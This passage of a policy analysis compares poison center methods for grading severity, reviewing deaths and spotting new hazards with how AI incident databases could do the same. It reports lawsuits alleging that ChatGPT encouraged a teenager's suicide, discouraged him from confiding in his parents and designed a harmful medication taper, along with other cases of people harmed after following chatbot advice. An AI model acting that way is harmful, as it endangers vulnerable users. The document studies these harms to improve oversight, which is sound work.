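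The same calculation works for the real NPDS figures. In 2022, 206,103 human exposures, or 10%, had a moderate, major or fatal outcome. If every potentially toxic case lost to follow-up had also been serious, the share would have been 14%. For unintentional exposures alone, the share would have risen from 3.1% to 5.9%, because the centers lost almost as many potentially toxic cases as they confirmed serious ones. Even with millions of follow-up contacts, the estimate for an important group can therefore be uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

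CSET's 100 incidents give a much wider range. The annotators confirmed harm in 41 and could not tell in 44, so between 41% and 85% caused harm. This range covers only whether any harm occurred, which is a simpler question than how severe it was.

### Can unlike harms share one scale?

A common severity scale helps an organization with limited staff choose which hazard to investigate first. If financial losses, psychological crises and injuries are each rated on a separate scale, the organization still has to choose among them but has less basis for comparing them.

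Poison centers already grade very different injuries on a single scale. A narrowed esophagus and a cardiac arrest are both major effects in NPDS, although one may make it hard to eat for years and the other can kill within minutes. The Poisoning Severity Score also puts lung and kidney problems on the same scale. The grades work reasonably well because doctors can ask whether a problem in any organ needs treatment, threatens life, or will leave lasting damage.

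Similar questions apply to financial and psychological harms. A person may recover from a theft quickly, slowly or never, and may or may not need help. A shared scale therefore seems workable for harms to identifiable people, even if nobody can prove that a moderate financial loss is exactly as bad as a moderate illness.

Harm to democratic norms, or a small loss of privacy for a million people, is much harder to include in a severity scale. There may be no patient to follow, and recovery may have no clear meaning. Hoffmann and Frase note that reasonable people often disagree about what counts as intangible harm, so they are unlikely to agree on how severe it is.

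The MIT tracker also lets users chart incidents by their highest rating in any category, which puts a 4 for privacy beside a 4 for physical harm. A reader who sees only the chart may reasonably assume that the two are equally bad, though Mylius did not claim that ratings are equivalent across categories. The chart is convenient for finding incidents worth reading about, but a poor basis for deciding which kind of harm deserves the most money.

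Converting every harm to dollars would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to set a price on a psychotic episode or a false accusation of fraud, and the ranking would depend on that price. Dollar values might help a government compare the costs and benefits of a rule, but in an incident record they would replace a fact about the victim with a disputed valuation.

AI incident databases could use the shared grades for financial, psychological and physical harm to individuals and describe harms to institutions or the public separately. To test whether the grades are comparable, they could ask raters to read pairs of cases with the same grade but different kinds of harm and say which was worse. If raters nearly always judged the injury worse than the financial loss, the financial thresholds would be too low.

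Nobody should average severity grades. On the Poisoning Severity Score, one patient who died (grade 4) and three who had no symptoms (grade 0) have an average of 1, the grade for a minor poisoning.

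## Judging whether the product caused the harm

A man takes a few extra heart pills by mistake and dies that night of a heart attack that may have started before he opened the bottle. The medical outcome code records his death, but not whether the pills contributed to it. Reviewers judge that separately, on a six-category scale called the Relative Contribution to Fatality (RCF).

### How poison centers review a death

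The center that handled the case writes it up. Its medical director or a deputy summarizes what happened, ranks the substances involved and proposes an RCF category. For the later steps, Gummin and colleagues refer readers to the procedure published with the 2008 data:

1. A lead reviewer from a different center, assigned at random, reads the evidence and makes an independent RCF judgment. This reviewer also checks the summary against the NPDS entries and corrects the ranking of substances if necessary.
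2. A peer reviewer goes over the lead reviewer's decisions and records any disagreement. If the lead reviewer is a medical director, the peer reviewer is a managing director, usually a pharmacist or nurse, and vice versa.
3. The two reviewers and the original author try to agree on a category. They take cases they cannot settle to a manager.

The reviewers use everything the center recorded, along with any hospital records, laboratory results and medical examiner's report it can get. The center often can't get these documents. Among the 2022 deaths that reviewers attributed at least partly to the exposure, they had hospital records for 46% and an autopsy report for 44%.

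For 2008, 28 volunteer toxicologists reviewed 1,756 deaths, and most of them led the reviews of about 66 deaths each. Assigning cases to other centers prevents a center from making the final decision about its own patient. But the peer reviewer sees the lead reviewer's decision before agreeing or disagreeing, so the two judgments are not fully independent.

The table gives the meaning of each category and the number of 2022 deaths in it.

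| RCF category | What the evidence supports | Deaths in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undoubtedly responsible | The substance caused the death, beyond a reasonable doubt | 1,229 (37.8%) |
| 2. Probably responsible | The substance caused the death, but some reasonable doubt remains | 1,122 (34.5%) |
| 3. Contributory | The substance helped cause the death but would not have been fatal without other factors | 271 (8.3%) |
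| 4. Probably not responsible | The substance probably did not cause the death | 142 (4.4%) |
| 5. Clearly not responsible | The substance did not cause the death, beyond a reasonable doubt | 66 (2.0%) |
| 6. Unknown | Too little evidence to decide either way | 425 (13.1%) |

The first three categories count as exposure-related and include 2,622 of the 3,255 recorded deaths, or 80.6%. The remaining 19.4% did not necessarily have other causes, because reviewers put twice as many deaths in "unknown" as in the two "not responsible" categories together.

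### Direct and indirect reports

Poison centers had handled or answered questions about 2,072 of the people who died. The centers learned of the other 1,183 indirectly, mostly from medical examiners or the news media.

Reviewers attributed 72% of the direct deaths and 96% of the indirect ones to the exposure. A medical examiner who sends a poison center a list of overdose deaths has already decided that they were overdoses, which probably explains much of the gap. Indirect reports also get a weaker review, because the national team has not reviewed them since 2010 and the center that files one chooses the RCF category itself. The overall figure of 80.6% therefore mixes two kinds of judgment.

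Indirect reports can also change the yearly total without any change in the number of people dying. The *AAPCC 2006 Annual Report of the NPDS* lists 1,415 direct deaths and 100 indirect ones. By 2022 the total had more than doubled, but direct deaths had risen by only 46%. Indirect reports accounted for 62% of the increase in the total. The indirect count peaked at 2,482 in 2020. If centers had received that many in 2022, the total would have been 4,554 instead of 3,255.

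The two groups also died in different circumstances. Among exposure-related deaths in 2022, suspected suicides made up 54% of the direct reports and about 5% of the indirect ones, while drug abuse made up 10% of the direct reports and 86% of the indirect ones. Abuse is the most common circumstance in the combined figures, although suspected suicide was about five times as common as abuse among the patients poison centers dealt with.

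AIID's editors learn of deaths from news stories and court filings, so nearly all of its fatal incidents resemble indirect reports. An increase in the number recorded could come from more deaths, more lawsuits or more interest from journalists.

### A checklist for drug reactions

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient becomes ill after taking a medicine at the normal dose. Many use the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions published in 1981. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug earns two points. It earns another if the patient improved after stopping, and two more if the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. Other questions cover alternative causes, the drug's level in the blood and earlier reports of the same reaction. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

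The man who ate sodium bromide would score about 8, although nobody seriously doubts that bromide made him ill. He would get no points for a second exposure because no doctor would give him bromide again as a test. RCF reviewers can judge such a case as a whole, but two reviewers may judge it differently, and a checklist makes it easier to find out why.

The scale also helps raters agree. Its developers asked six physicians and pharmacists to judge 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of raters agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they simply chose a category, and on 83% to 92% when they used the scale's ten questions. Raters who follow the same checklist can still agree on a wrong answer.

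*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* measured how consistently reviewers judged hospital care over time. In 31 cases, the same committee member reviewed the same patient's record twice. The two judgments matched in 81% of cases on whether care had harmed the patient (a kappa of 0.61), but in only 57% on whether the harm had been preventable. The committee also considered whether 22 of the events might have contributed to a death. It answered yes for 21 in the first round and for all 22 in the second, but this agreement mainly reflects how easy it is to say that something "possibly" contributed.

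Several of the Naranjo questions can't be answered after a death linked to a chatbot, because nobody can observe whether the person improves after stopping use or gets worse after resuming it. A panel reviewing AI incidents could still borrow the method of asking separate questions before giving an overall judgment.

### A death linked to ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. According to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, they believe ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)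 lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and users' access to emergency services. That November, in its answer to the complaint, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

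No court has decided who is right. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including this one, so that the parties could share evidence and the court could settle common legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company separately in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The families were still fighting their cases when KQED, a public broadcaster, published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December.

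The two sides' main factual claims don't necessarily contradict each other. A teenager could have had suicidal thoughts for years and still have been pushed further by a chatbot. ChatGPT could also have recommended help many times and given harmful replies in between. A review panel would have to find out what happened in what order, for which it would need at least the following:

| Evidence | What it could help establish |
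|---|---|
| The complete chat history, with times and any deleted conversations | What ChatGPT wrote, what it was replying to, and whether its replies changed over time |
| The model version and safeguards in use on each date | Whether a known fault or a recent update could explain the replies |
| Medical, counseling and school records from before and after he began using ChatGPT | Whether his condition was already getting worse, and how fast |
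| Interviews with relatives, friends and teachers | Whether he withdrew from people, and what else was happening in his life |
| Searches, messages and other online activity | Whether he found the same information or encouragement elsewhere |
| The medical examiner's report | The physical cause and time of death |

It would seem more likely that ChatGPT contributed if the evidence showed that he was stable until the conversations changed, and less likely if it showed that he had made up his mind beforehand and had the same information from another source. If the records were incomplete, the right category might be "unknown".

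The order of the messages matters more than how often a phrase occurs. A father whose 15-year-old son died told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count shows what the conversations were about, but it doesn't show their effect, and neither does OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help.

### Why this is harder than most poisonings

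A toxicologist reviewing an overdose can compare the amount of a drug in the blood with amounts that have killed other people. This may be difficult, especially when more than one substance is involved, as in 55% of the exposure-related direct deaths in 2022. Reviewers can then rank two drugs as equally likely causes, but they still have a physical trace of each drug and decades of experience with most drugs.

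In a suicide by poisoning, the RCF covers only whether the poison killed the person, not what led them to take it. Reviewers attributed 866 suspected suicides in 2022 to an exposure without having to decide how much depression, a divorce or a cruel message had contributed. In a chatbot case, the physical cause of death is often clear, and the dispute is entirely about what led the person to act. The success of RCF reviews is therefore weak evidence that a panel could judge chatbot deaths as reliably.

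Poison center reviewers also have trouble determining the circumstances of a death. Six toxicologists with pediatric expertise examined the 2022 deaths of people under 19, and Gummin and colleagues report that neither the reason code nor the written summary often captured the circumstances. The toxicologists wanted centers to get more information from police and child protection services, including how the child had obtained the substance.

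Prior illness makes the cause particularly hard to judge. Someone who is becoming more depressed may talk to a chatbot more as a result, so long and increasingly bleak conversations could be a cause of the decline, a symptom of it, or both. Unlike the dose in a tablet, the chatbot's replies also depend on what the person writes.

The panel would then have to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. The person might have called a friend, searched the web, used a different chatbot or recovered without help. AIID's editors consider the same question when they apply its but-for test, but they only need to decide whether the AI probably made a difference. A panel that wanted to separate "probably responsible" from "contributory" would have to say how much the other factors mattered, which may be impossible to know for a single person.

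Some deaths linked to chatbots should be easier to judge. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A panel could compare the schedule in the chat log with her prescriptions, her remaining tablets and the drug level in her blood. It would still have to consider whether a doctor had advised her to cut down, and whether she might have died anyway, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. But the mechanism is established, because doctors know that reducing these medicines too quickly can cause seizures.

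### A review panel for AI deaths

AIID has no investigators of its own. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed its 962 incidents as of March 2025 and found that only 48 had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgment from the developer or deployer. The database's team had also planned for AI safety experts to suggest possible technical causes, but no incident had such a label yet. The paper contrasts this with the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Regulators investigated that crash and published their reports, and a researcher later used public accounts of it to identify 24 sources of risk.

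A panel reviewing deaths possibly involving AI could assign three members to each case: a physician with expertise in that type of death, an engineer who understands the system, and a death investigator, such as a medical examiner. For a suicide, the physician would be a psychiatrist. A trained interviewer would prepare the case file, as the poison center does for a fatality review.

The members should rate the case separately before they discuss it. *Determining Mortality Rates Attributable to Clostridium difficile Infection* describes how three Ontario hospitals did this when they reviewed deaths among patients with a bowel infection. Three physicians independently read an anonymous summary of each death and chose a category, then met to reach a consensus. The first hospital had no category for an infection that "strongly" contributed to a death, so one was added in response to the reviewers'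 feedback. An AI panel might need the same distinction, because a single "contributory" category would cover both a chatbot that played a minor part and one that was among the main influences.

Each member would answer three questions before giving an overall rating:

- Did the AI system produce the output or take the action that the family or another source describes?
- Did that output or action influence what the person did?
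- Did what the person did cause the death?

In the epilepsy case, the chat log might be enough to answer the first question, and the third would be the hardest. In a suicide, the second would usually be the hardest. The panel should publish its answer to each question separately. It should also publish how often its members agreed before their discussion, so that readers can judge how far to trust the overall ratings.

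Fifty lawsuits seems a manageable number. Most of the 2008 poison center volunteers each led more cases than that in a single review, although a long chat history could take days to read. The panel could start with a dozen well-documented cases and give each to two separate teams. If the teams often disagreed about the same evidence, the database should report the deaths as "AI involvement alleged" until there was a better method.

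A panel would do little to reveal a new hazard early, because it would begin work months after the death. It would mainly improve the measurement of severity. At present, a database can be used to count alleged AI deaths, but not to determine in how many of them an independent expert thinks the AI played a part.

### Logs, lawsuits and legal fault

The panel would depend on chat logs and company records that it has no power to demand. A court can order a company to hand them over, usually on condition that the other side keeps them confidential. If the parties then settle, the evidence may never become public. A law could give an official panel access, as laws do for air crash investigators. Without such a law, the panel would have to rely on families' consent and on agreements with companies, and it should report how often each company refused.

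A lawsuit can produce better evidence than any volunteer panel could collect, but it gives both sides reasons to limit what others see. In September 2026, social media companies and teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A judge may exclude such evidence because it would prejudice the jury, but a panel investigating what harmed a teenager would need to consider it, with strict protection for the family's privacy.

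Lawyers would also want to use the panel's conclusions. If a rating of "probably responsible" could help decide a lawsuit worth millions of dollars, companies would stop cooperating, and families might too if they feared a rating that would hurt their case. The panel could publish yearly totals and withhold its ratings of individual cases until the litigation ended. But Swift reports that the ChatGPT litigation could last for years, so outsiders might have to wait that long to check the panel's work.

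Poison centers send each death to outside reviewers. The AI panel should likewise exclude anyone who works for the developer or has been a paid expert for either side. The developer's engineers could answer questions about the system but should not vote. Any money from AI companies should go through a common fund, and the donors should have no say.

The panel should not rule on legal fault, which is separate from causation. Reviewers ranked acetaminophen first among the substances responsible for 221 deaths in 2022, but this doesn't mean that its manufacturers did anything wrong. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn that calling an AI system "implicated" does not mean that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases have to show more than a causal link. They allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, according to National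 Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Conversely, a company might release a chatbot with careless safeguards, and a user might die from a cause unrelated to the chatbot. A panel would rate the chatbot "clearly not responsible" for the death, but a regulator could still penalize the company for the safeguards.

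## Detecting a new hazard

A fatality review covers one death at a time and may finish months later. Noticing that a product has recently started hurting people requires picking out an unusual case, or an unusual number of cases, from the more than 6,600 records that reach NPDS each day. Software makes the first selection using surveillance definitions, which are stored rules that raise an alert when case numbers or case features meet set conditions. Each alert is called an anomaly, and experts then judge whether it matters.

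### Counting cases and searching for cases

A volume definition compares the current number of cases with the number in a baseline period. *Assessing the public health impact of using poison center data* (Wang, Law and colleagues, 2018) describes two that cover the whole country. One compares each poison center's calls in every hour with five years of that center's hourly data. The other counts calls nationwide over 24 hours that report a particular clinical effect, such as a rash or diarrhea.

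Poison centers, health departments and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can also write their own definitions of what to count. According to Gummin and colleagues, a definition can cover anything from human exposures to requests for information, in an area as small as a ZIP code, and the count is compared with a baseline of one to five years.

A case-based definition matches any single record that has particular features. Its author combines fields such as substance, clinical effects and medical outcome with AND, OR and NOT. For instance, a definition might match records of people who swallowed hand sanitizer and then had trouble seeing. That combination would suggest methanol, a toxic alcohol that doesn't belong in the product, and a single case would justify a telephone call. CDC uses definitions of this kind for agents such as anthrax and botulism, where waiting for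 a second case could be disastrous.

A volume definition can detect a hazard that nobody anticipated if the hazard produces enough calls. Case-based definitions need only one matching patient, but somebody has to know in advance what to look for. *Case Studies In The Use Of The National Poison Data System Npds* (2022), which examines anomalies from 2008, describes them as especially useful during an outbreak, when investigators already know the agent or the symptoms. When single matches are too common to investigate, NPDS users can also count the records that match a combination of criteria and compare the count with past years.

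### The threshold formula

NPDS volume definitions use the historical limits method, as Law, Burkom and Schier (2017) explain in *Improving Detection of Call Clusters through Surveillance of Poison Center Data*. In general form, the method raises an alert when

**C > μ + kσ**

C is the current count, μ is the average count for comparable periods in the baseline, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much those past counts varied. k sets how unusual a count must be to trigger an alert. CDC used a k of 2 when it applied the method to its weekly charts of infectious diseases. A higher k produces fewer alerts but misses smaller clusters.

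The human exposures counted in *National poison center statistics, 2024* work out at about four per center per hour. For a center that averages exactly four cases in a given hour, with a standard deviation of 2, the calculation is:

- With k = 2, the threshold is 4 + (2 × 2) = 8, so nine cases raise an alert.
- With k = 3, the threshold is 4 + (3 × 2) = 10, so it takes eleven.

If callers act independently, chance alone will produce nine or more cases in about 2% of such hours. With 24 hourly counts from each of 55 centers, there would be 1,320 comparisons and about 28 chance alerts a day. Raising k to 3 would cut the alerts to about four a day. These figures are rough because real centers differ in size and have busy and quiet hours.

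Suppose a faulty heater fills an apartment building with carbon monoxide, and this center records seven residents as cases within an hour. With the usual four, that makes eleven cases, enough for an alert at either setting. If seven people in seven states had instead used the same faulty model of heater at home, each center would have had about five cases and none would have raised an alert. The national count for a clinical effect might pick them up, but not if the effect is headache, which many callers report every day.

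Slow growth is also hard to detect this way. Wang and colleagues report that calls about electronic cigarettes rose from one a month in September 2010 to 215 a month in February 2014. Even the higher figure is about one call per center per week, too few to noticeably change a center's hourly total. The increase is obvious in monthly counts of e-cigarette calls, but someone has to decide to count those calls separately.

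### From an automatic email to the health department

The software emails each anomaly to the people responsible for the definition, who may work for America's Poison Centers, a single poison center or a public health agency. For the apartment building, a toxicologist on the national surveillance team would open the eleven cases. The toxicologist would dismiss the anomaly if the cases involved eleven unrelated products, but would look more closely if seven people in the same neighborhood had headaches and nausea.

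Reviewers classify an anomaly as a potential incident of public health significance if it meets any one of seven criteria. These include an obvious geographic pattern, unusual severity, a credible threat, and symptoms that the exposure doesn't normally cause. An anomaly also qualifies if it belongs to an existing state or national investigation, so the authorities already know about some of the incidents that reviewers confirm.

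The toxicologist then contacts the center that took the calls, by phone or through a message system in NPDS, to ask, for example, whether the callers live in the same building and whether the fire department has been there. If the answers point to a public health problem, the center alerts the local or state health department, unless it has already done so. The national team also alerts CDC to such problems.

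In May 2013 CDC itself began emailing state health departments and poison centers about these incidents, and it had sent 177 notices by the end of 2016. One concerned hotel staff exposed to chemicals from an illegal drug laboratory in a guest room. After the health department learned of the incident from CDC's email, the staff got proper treatment and the room was decontaminated.

A center's records reach NPDS within minutes, but Mowry and colleagues describe the review of anomalies as daily, so an alert could wait for hours. That is too slow to protect people calling about a carbon monoxide leak, so the specialist on the phone has to tell them to get out. Surveillance can still help protect the neighbors or, if the leak is in a hotel, the room's next guests.

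### How many anomalies matter

NPDS surveillance detected over 469,000 anomalies from September 2006 to the 2022 report, according to Gummin and colleagues. Reviewers confirmed over 2,900 of them, about one in 160, as significant for public health. The total averages between 75 and 80 anomalies a day. If each one took five minutes to dismiss, expert reviewers would spend more than six hours a day on them.

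Strictly, a false alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods that produce an alert. In the example above it was about 2%, the share of ordinary hours in which the center's count exceeded the threshold. The one-in-160 ratio is closer to the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, so it does not mean that the system has a false alarm rate of 99.4%.

Even for that purpose, the ratio has faults. One gas leak can raise a center's total and the national counts for two symptoms, producing three anomalies from one incident. An anomaly can also be a real cluster of calls that needs no response from the health department, such as when a whole school class eats berries that prove harmless. A case-based definition for anthrax may be deliberately written to match every caller who is worried about white powder.

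The number of successes also depends on judgment. *Using poison center data for national public health surveillance* (2012) reports that NPDS detected 22 events of public health significance in 2009. A later study counted 522 potential incidents between 2008 and 2012, an average of 104 a year. The year 2009 may have been unusual, but the gap probably also reflects different ideas of what counts as significant.

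That later study is Law, Sheikh and colleagues (2014), *Incidents of potential public health significance identified using national surveillance*. It reviewed the incidents that epidemiologists and toxicologists had selected from five years of anomalies:

| Type of definition | Potential incidents, 2008–2012 | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Call volume at one center | 384 | 229 involved gas or fumes, and carbon monoxide was the leading substance with 92 |
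| National volume for a clinical effect | 138 | 58 involved gas or fumes, including 20 with carbon monoxide |
| Case-based (11 definitions) | Not counted in the same way | The botulism definition had the highest share of matches with the illness it was meant to find |

Volume definitions are well suited to detecting gas leaks because a leak affects several people in one place at once. The findings are therefore weaker evidence that the system can detect a defective product sold across the country, which may hurt only one person in each city.

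Law, Burkom and Schier later reported that fewer than 4% of the call-volume anomalies in a five-year dataset were potential incidents. They tried to reduce useless alerts by dividing calls into 20 categories, such as pesticides, drugs of abuse, and contaminated food and water, and applying the formula to each. They tested this on calls to ten centers between January 2009 and July 2015. When they counted calls over periods shorter than eight hours, the 20 categories together produced far fewer alerts than the undivided calls.

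A rule that raises fewer alerts saves time, but it may also miss real incidents. Its sensitivity, the share of real incidents it detects, therefore matters too, and the researchers listed this as something still to be measured. Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the incidents that NPDS should have caught. To get around this, *Assessment of National Poison Data System Algorithms to identify Public Health Events* (Law, Burkom and colleagues, 2014) proposed inserting invented clusters into seven years of real hourly counts to see which rules found them. It also considered simulating late uploads, since a cluster that arrives in pieces is easier to miss.

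### Did the health departments already know?

A correct alert can still come too late to be useful. To find out how often this happened, CDC sent state epidemiologists a questionnaire three days after a notice. Wang and colleagues analyzed the results for 2015 and 2016, when CDC identified 136 potentially significant anomalies and sent 126 notices. It followed up with 120 questionnaires and received 59 replies.

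In 32 of the 59 replies, the respondent had already known about the incident. In the other 27 (46%), the respondent learned of it from the notice. Respondents said the notice had contributed to public health action in 17 of those 27 cases (63%), but in only 3 of the 32 where they already knew.

Half of the questionnaires never came back. If the departments already knew about every incident with a missing reply, only 23% of the 120 notices alerted a department to an incident it didn't know about. If they knew about none of those incidents, the figure would be 73%. Even at 23%, CDC alerted a department to a new incident roughly once a month.

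Gummin and colleagues acknowledge that NPDS surveillance typically detects the response to an event. Between 30 April and 11 September 2010, for example, NPDS identified 1,766 calls related to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, including 1,088 that reported a possible exposure. Officials already knew about the spill and used the calls to track the number of exposures and decide what to tell the public.

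This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes software will find hazards before people do. It matters less when a poisoning has had no publicity. The hotel staff had already been exposed when CDC sent its notice, but the health department could still prevent further exposures. A dangerous consumer product may also have had no publicity, and calls about it may be the first sign of trouble. NPDS seems best suited to alerting officials to local incidents they have missed and tracking large ones they already know about. The evidence that it detects entirely new hazards is weaker.

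### Laundry detergent pods

In 2012, people at two poison centers told CDC and the national association that several children had become ill after swallowing the contents of laundry detergent pods, which are small dissolvable capsules of concentrated detergent. Wang and colleagues credit this warning with starting the national response to the new hazard. They mention no earlier anomaly, although one could have gone unnoticed among the thousands that year.

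Once people knew what to look for, they quickly established the size of the problem using NPDS. Centers reported 485 exposures to the pods between 17 May and 17 June 2012. Of these, 96% involved children aged five or younger, and the most common effects included vomiting, drowsiness, and coughing or choking.

A specialist expects vomiting in a child who has swallowed detergent, but not drowsiness, so two or three sleepy toddlers may be enough to suggest that this product is different. The software would have needed a rule that combined detergent with drowsiness, and nobody had a reason to write one. Rules based on volume would also have worked poorly, because the 485 exposures amount to about 15 a day across the country and a new product may not have its own code yet.

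Besides software that detects unusual case counts, poison centers need a quick way for specialists to report a hunch. An AI incident database could give its editors the same option, since they may notice that three lawsuits describe the same odd chatbot behavior long before the number of incidents looks unusual.

### A shellfish alert in British Columbia

British Columbia, Canada, has a case-based rule that its developers have described and tested in unusual detail. According to *Near-Real-Time Surveillance of Illnesses Related to Shellfish Consumption in British Columbia* (Wan, McIntyre and colleagues, 2018), the rule is meant to find people with shellfish poisoning, which can cause paralysis and death. Doctors must report cases of the paralytic form, but no clinical test exists for shellfish toxins, so laboratories can't report cases as they usually would.

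Every hour, software searches the poison center's cases from the past 24 hours. The longer window allows for cases that take several hours to close. It raises an alert if a record meets all six conditions:

- The call came from within the province.
- The case concerns a human.
- It concerns an actual exposure, not a general question.
- The reason code is food poisoning, an adverse reaction to food, or a general unintentional exposure.
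- The specialist's notes contain "clam", "mussel", "oyster", "shellfish", "paralytic" or "neurolytic".
- The software has not already raised an alert for the case.

A food safety specialist then reviews the case and decides whether to refer it to the regional health authority, whose officers can contact the patient.

The rule produced 79 alerts in 2015 and 2016. The specialists referred 46 and would have referred another five if the callers had agreed to follow-up. The rest included allergic reactions and at least one case involving oyster mushrooms. About two-thirds of the alerts were therefore useful, compared with fewer than one in 25 NPDS call-volume anomalies.

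Wan and colleagues also looked for cases the software had missed and found 11. Errors after software updates caused most of the misses, and six of the 11 cases warranted a referral. Adding "seafood" to the list of words identified 11 more cases, six of which involved foodborne illness from seafood. Both checks were possible because the center kept the notes for every call, including those that raised no alert.

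The British Columbia rule has an easier task than NPDS. It screens for one known group of illnesses in one province and produces about three alerts a month. But it is a good model for AI incidents because it works with small numbers and uses the specialist's notes where the codes are too broad.

### Two rules for AI incidents

A volume rule for AI could count the new incidents each month that involve the same class of system and the same kind of harm, such as "chatbot" and "physical illness or injury". It should include only events from the previous 90 days. Otherwise, when AIID's editors catch up on old incidents, as they did in early 2026, the added incidents would look like an outbreak.

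Few AI products have five years of comparable history, so the baseline would have to be shorter. The RADARS System, which monitors prescription drug abuse partly through poison center data, uses a suitable formula. It compares weekly counts with a one-year baseline and sets the alert threshold two standard deviations above the average, taking the square root of the average as the standard deviation. An AI rule could do the same with monthly counts. It should also require at least four incidents, because in a category that averages one every ten months, the formula alone would raise an alert for a single case.

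For a category that averages one incident a month, the threshold would be 1 + (2 × √1) = 3, so four incidents would raise an alert. Four or more would occur by chance in about 2% of months. A database that monitored 50 such categories would produce about one false alert a month on average, which is manageable. But if a faulty update tripled the true rate to three incidents a month, the rule would have only a 35% chance of raising an alert in the first month, and a 27% chance of raising none in the first three months.

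The same formula detects increases much more reliably when monthly counts are higher. With an average of 100 incidents a month, the threshold is 120, and even a 50% increase would almost certainly exceed it. But AIID added only about 36 incidents a month in early 2026, across all kinds of AI and harm.

The case-based rule could look for dangerous advice. It would raise an alert when a record meets all of these conditions:

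- The system is a chatbot or another AI assistant.
- It reportedly gave advice about a medicine, drug, chemical or food.
- The person reportedly followed the advice.
- The physical harm was moderate or worse, or the person could not be followed up and may have come to serious harm.
- The event became known in the past 12 months, and the database has not already raised an alert for it.

The man who ate sodium bromide would meet these conditions. The 19-year-old Californian who died after combining kratom with Xanax would also meet them if the report about ChatGPT's advice is accurate. The pregnant woman in New Jersey whose AI told her to call Poison Help would not, because the advice did her no harm.

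The table compares what the two rules would need. The reviewer times are estimates, and the case-based figure assumes that about one in ten new AIID incidents would match.

| | Volume rule | Case-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Class of system, kind of harm, date of event, date of report | Class of system, subject of the advice, whether the person followed it, actual harm, dates |
| Upload speed | Within a week of the first report | Within a day of the first report |
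| Baseline | At least 12 months of steady collection | None |
| Reviewer time | Half a day per alert, about half a day a month for 50 categories | One hour per alert, about four hours a month |
| Would it work in AIID now? | Not for most categories | Yes, if editors add the missing fields |

An alert from the volume rule takes longer to review because someone has to find out whether harms have increased or only reports of them. The OECD's monitor has many more incidents than AIID, which would give a volume rule more data, but the monitor also depends on news coverage. The rule would work better on official crash reports, which cover many more driverless car accidents than AIID does, or on the complaints an AI company receives. A company that receives thousands a day could compare the numbers before and after each update and might notice a fault within hours.

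In AIID, the case-based rule would mainly serve to get a case to someone who could act on it. The editors read every incident before publishing it, so the rule would find little that they had missed. The software could email a toxicologist and the chatbot's developer as soon as an editor entered the record, and the toxicologist could ask poison centers whether they had seen similar cases. Before relying on the rule, the editors should run it on past incidents and read a sample of those it rejects, as the British Columbia team did.

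Neither rule can make up for late reports. AIID could not have raised an alert about the bromide case before the journal published it in August 2025. A poison center could raise one sooner by searching its case notes every hour for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in cases with a moderate or worse outcome. The man's doctors consulted poison control, so if the center had asked in a follow-up call where he got the idea, it might have raised an alert in 2024.

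## What the counts leave out

NPDS figures are numerator data. They count reported exposures, but the system has no record of the denominator, the number of people who used the product. For example, centers recorded 1,195 exposures to chocolates, gummies and similar products made with psychedelic mushrooms between January 2023 and June 2025. According to America's Poison Centers, nearly 70% of these cases needed care in a health facility. Nobody knows how many people eat these products, and those who feel fine afterwards have no reason to call, so the 70% figure can't be applied to everyone who eats them.

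*National poison center statistics, 2024* divides all human exposures by the US population and gets about six per 1,000 people. This rate measures how often people report exposures, not the risk of using any particular product. It excludes cases handled by the online tool webPOISONCONTROL, so it falls when parents use the tool instead of phoning, even if just as many children are exposed.

Poison centers also miss most deaths. NPDS recorded 3,255 in 2022, including indirect reports. The National Safety Council counts 75,791 US poisoning deaths in 2024, down 24% from the year before. Even against that lower total, the centers learned of only about one death in 23. Opioid overdoses cause many of these deaths, and a person who finds someone unconscious calls an ambulance, not a poison center. Hospitals also treat many poisonings without consulting a center. Emergency departments had nearly 1.8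 million poisoning visits in 2023, while health care facilities accounted for fewer than 600,000 poison center cases in 2024.

### Fewer minor calls and more serious ones

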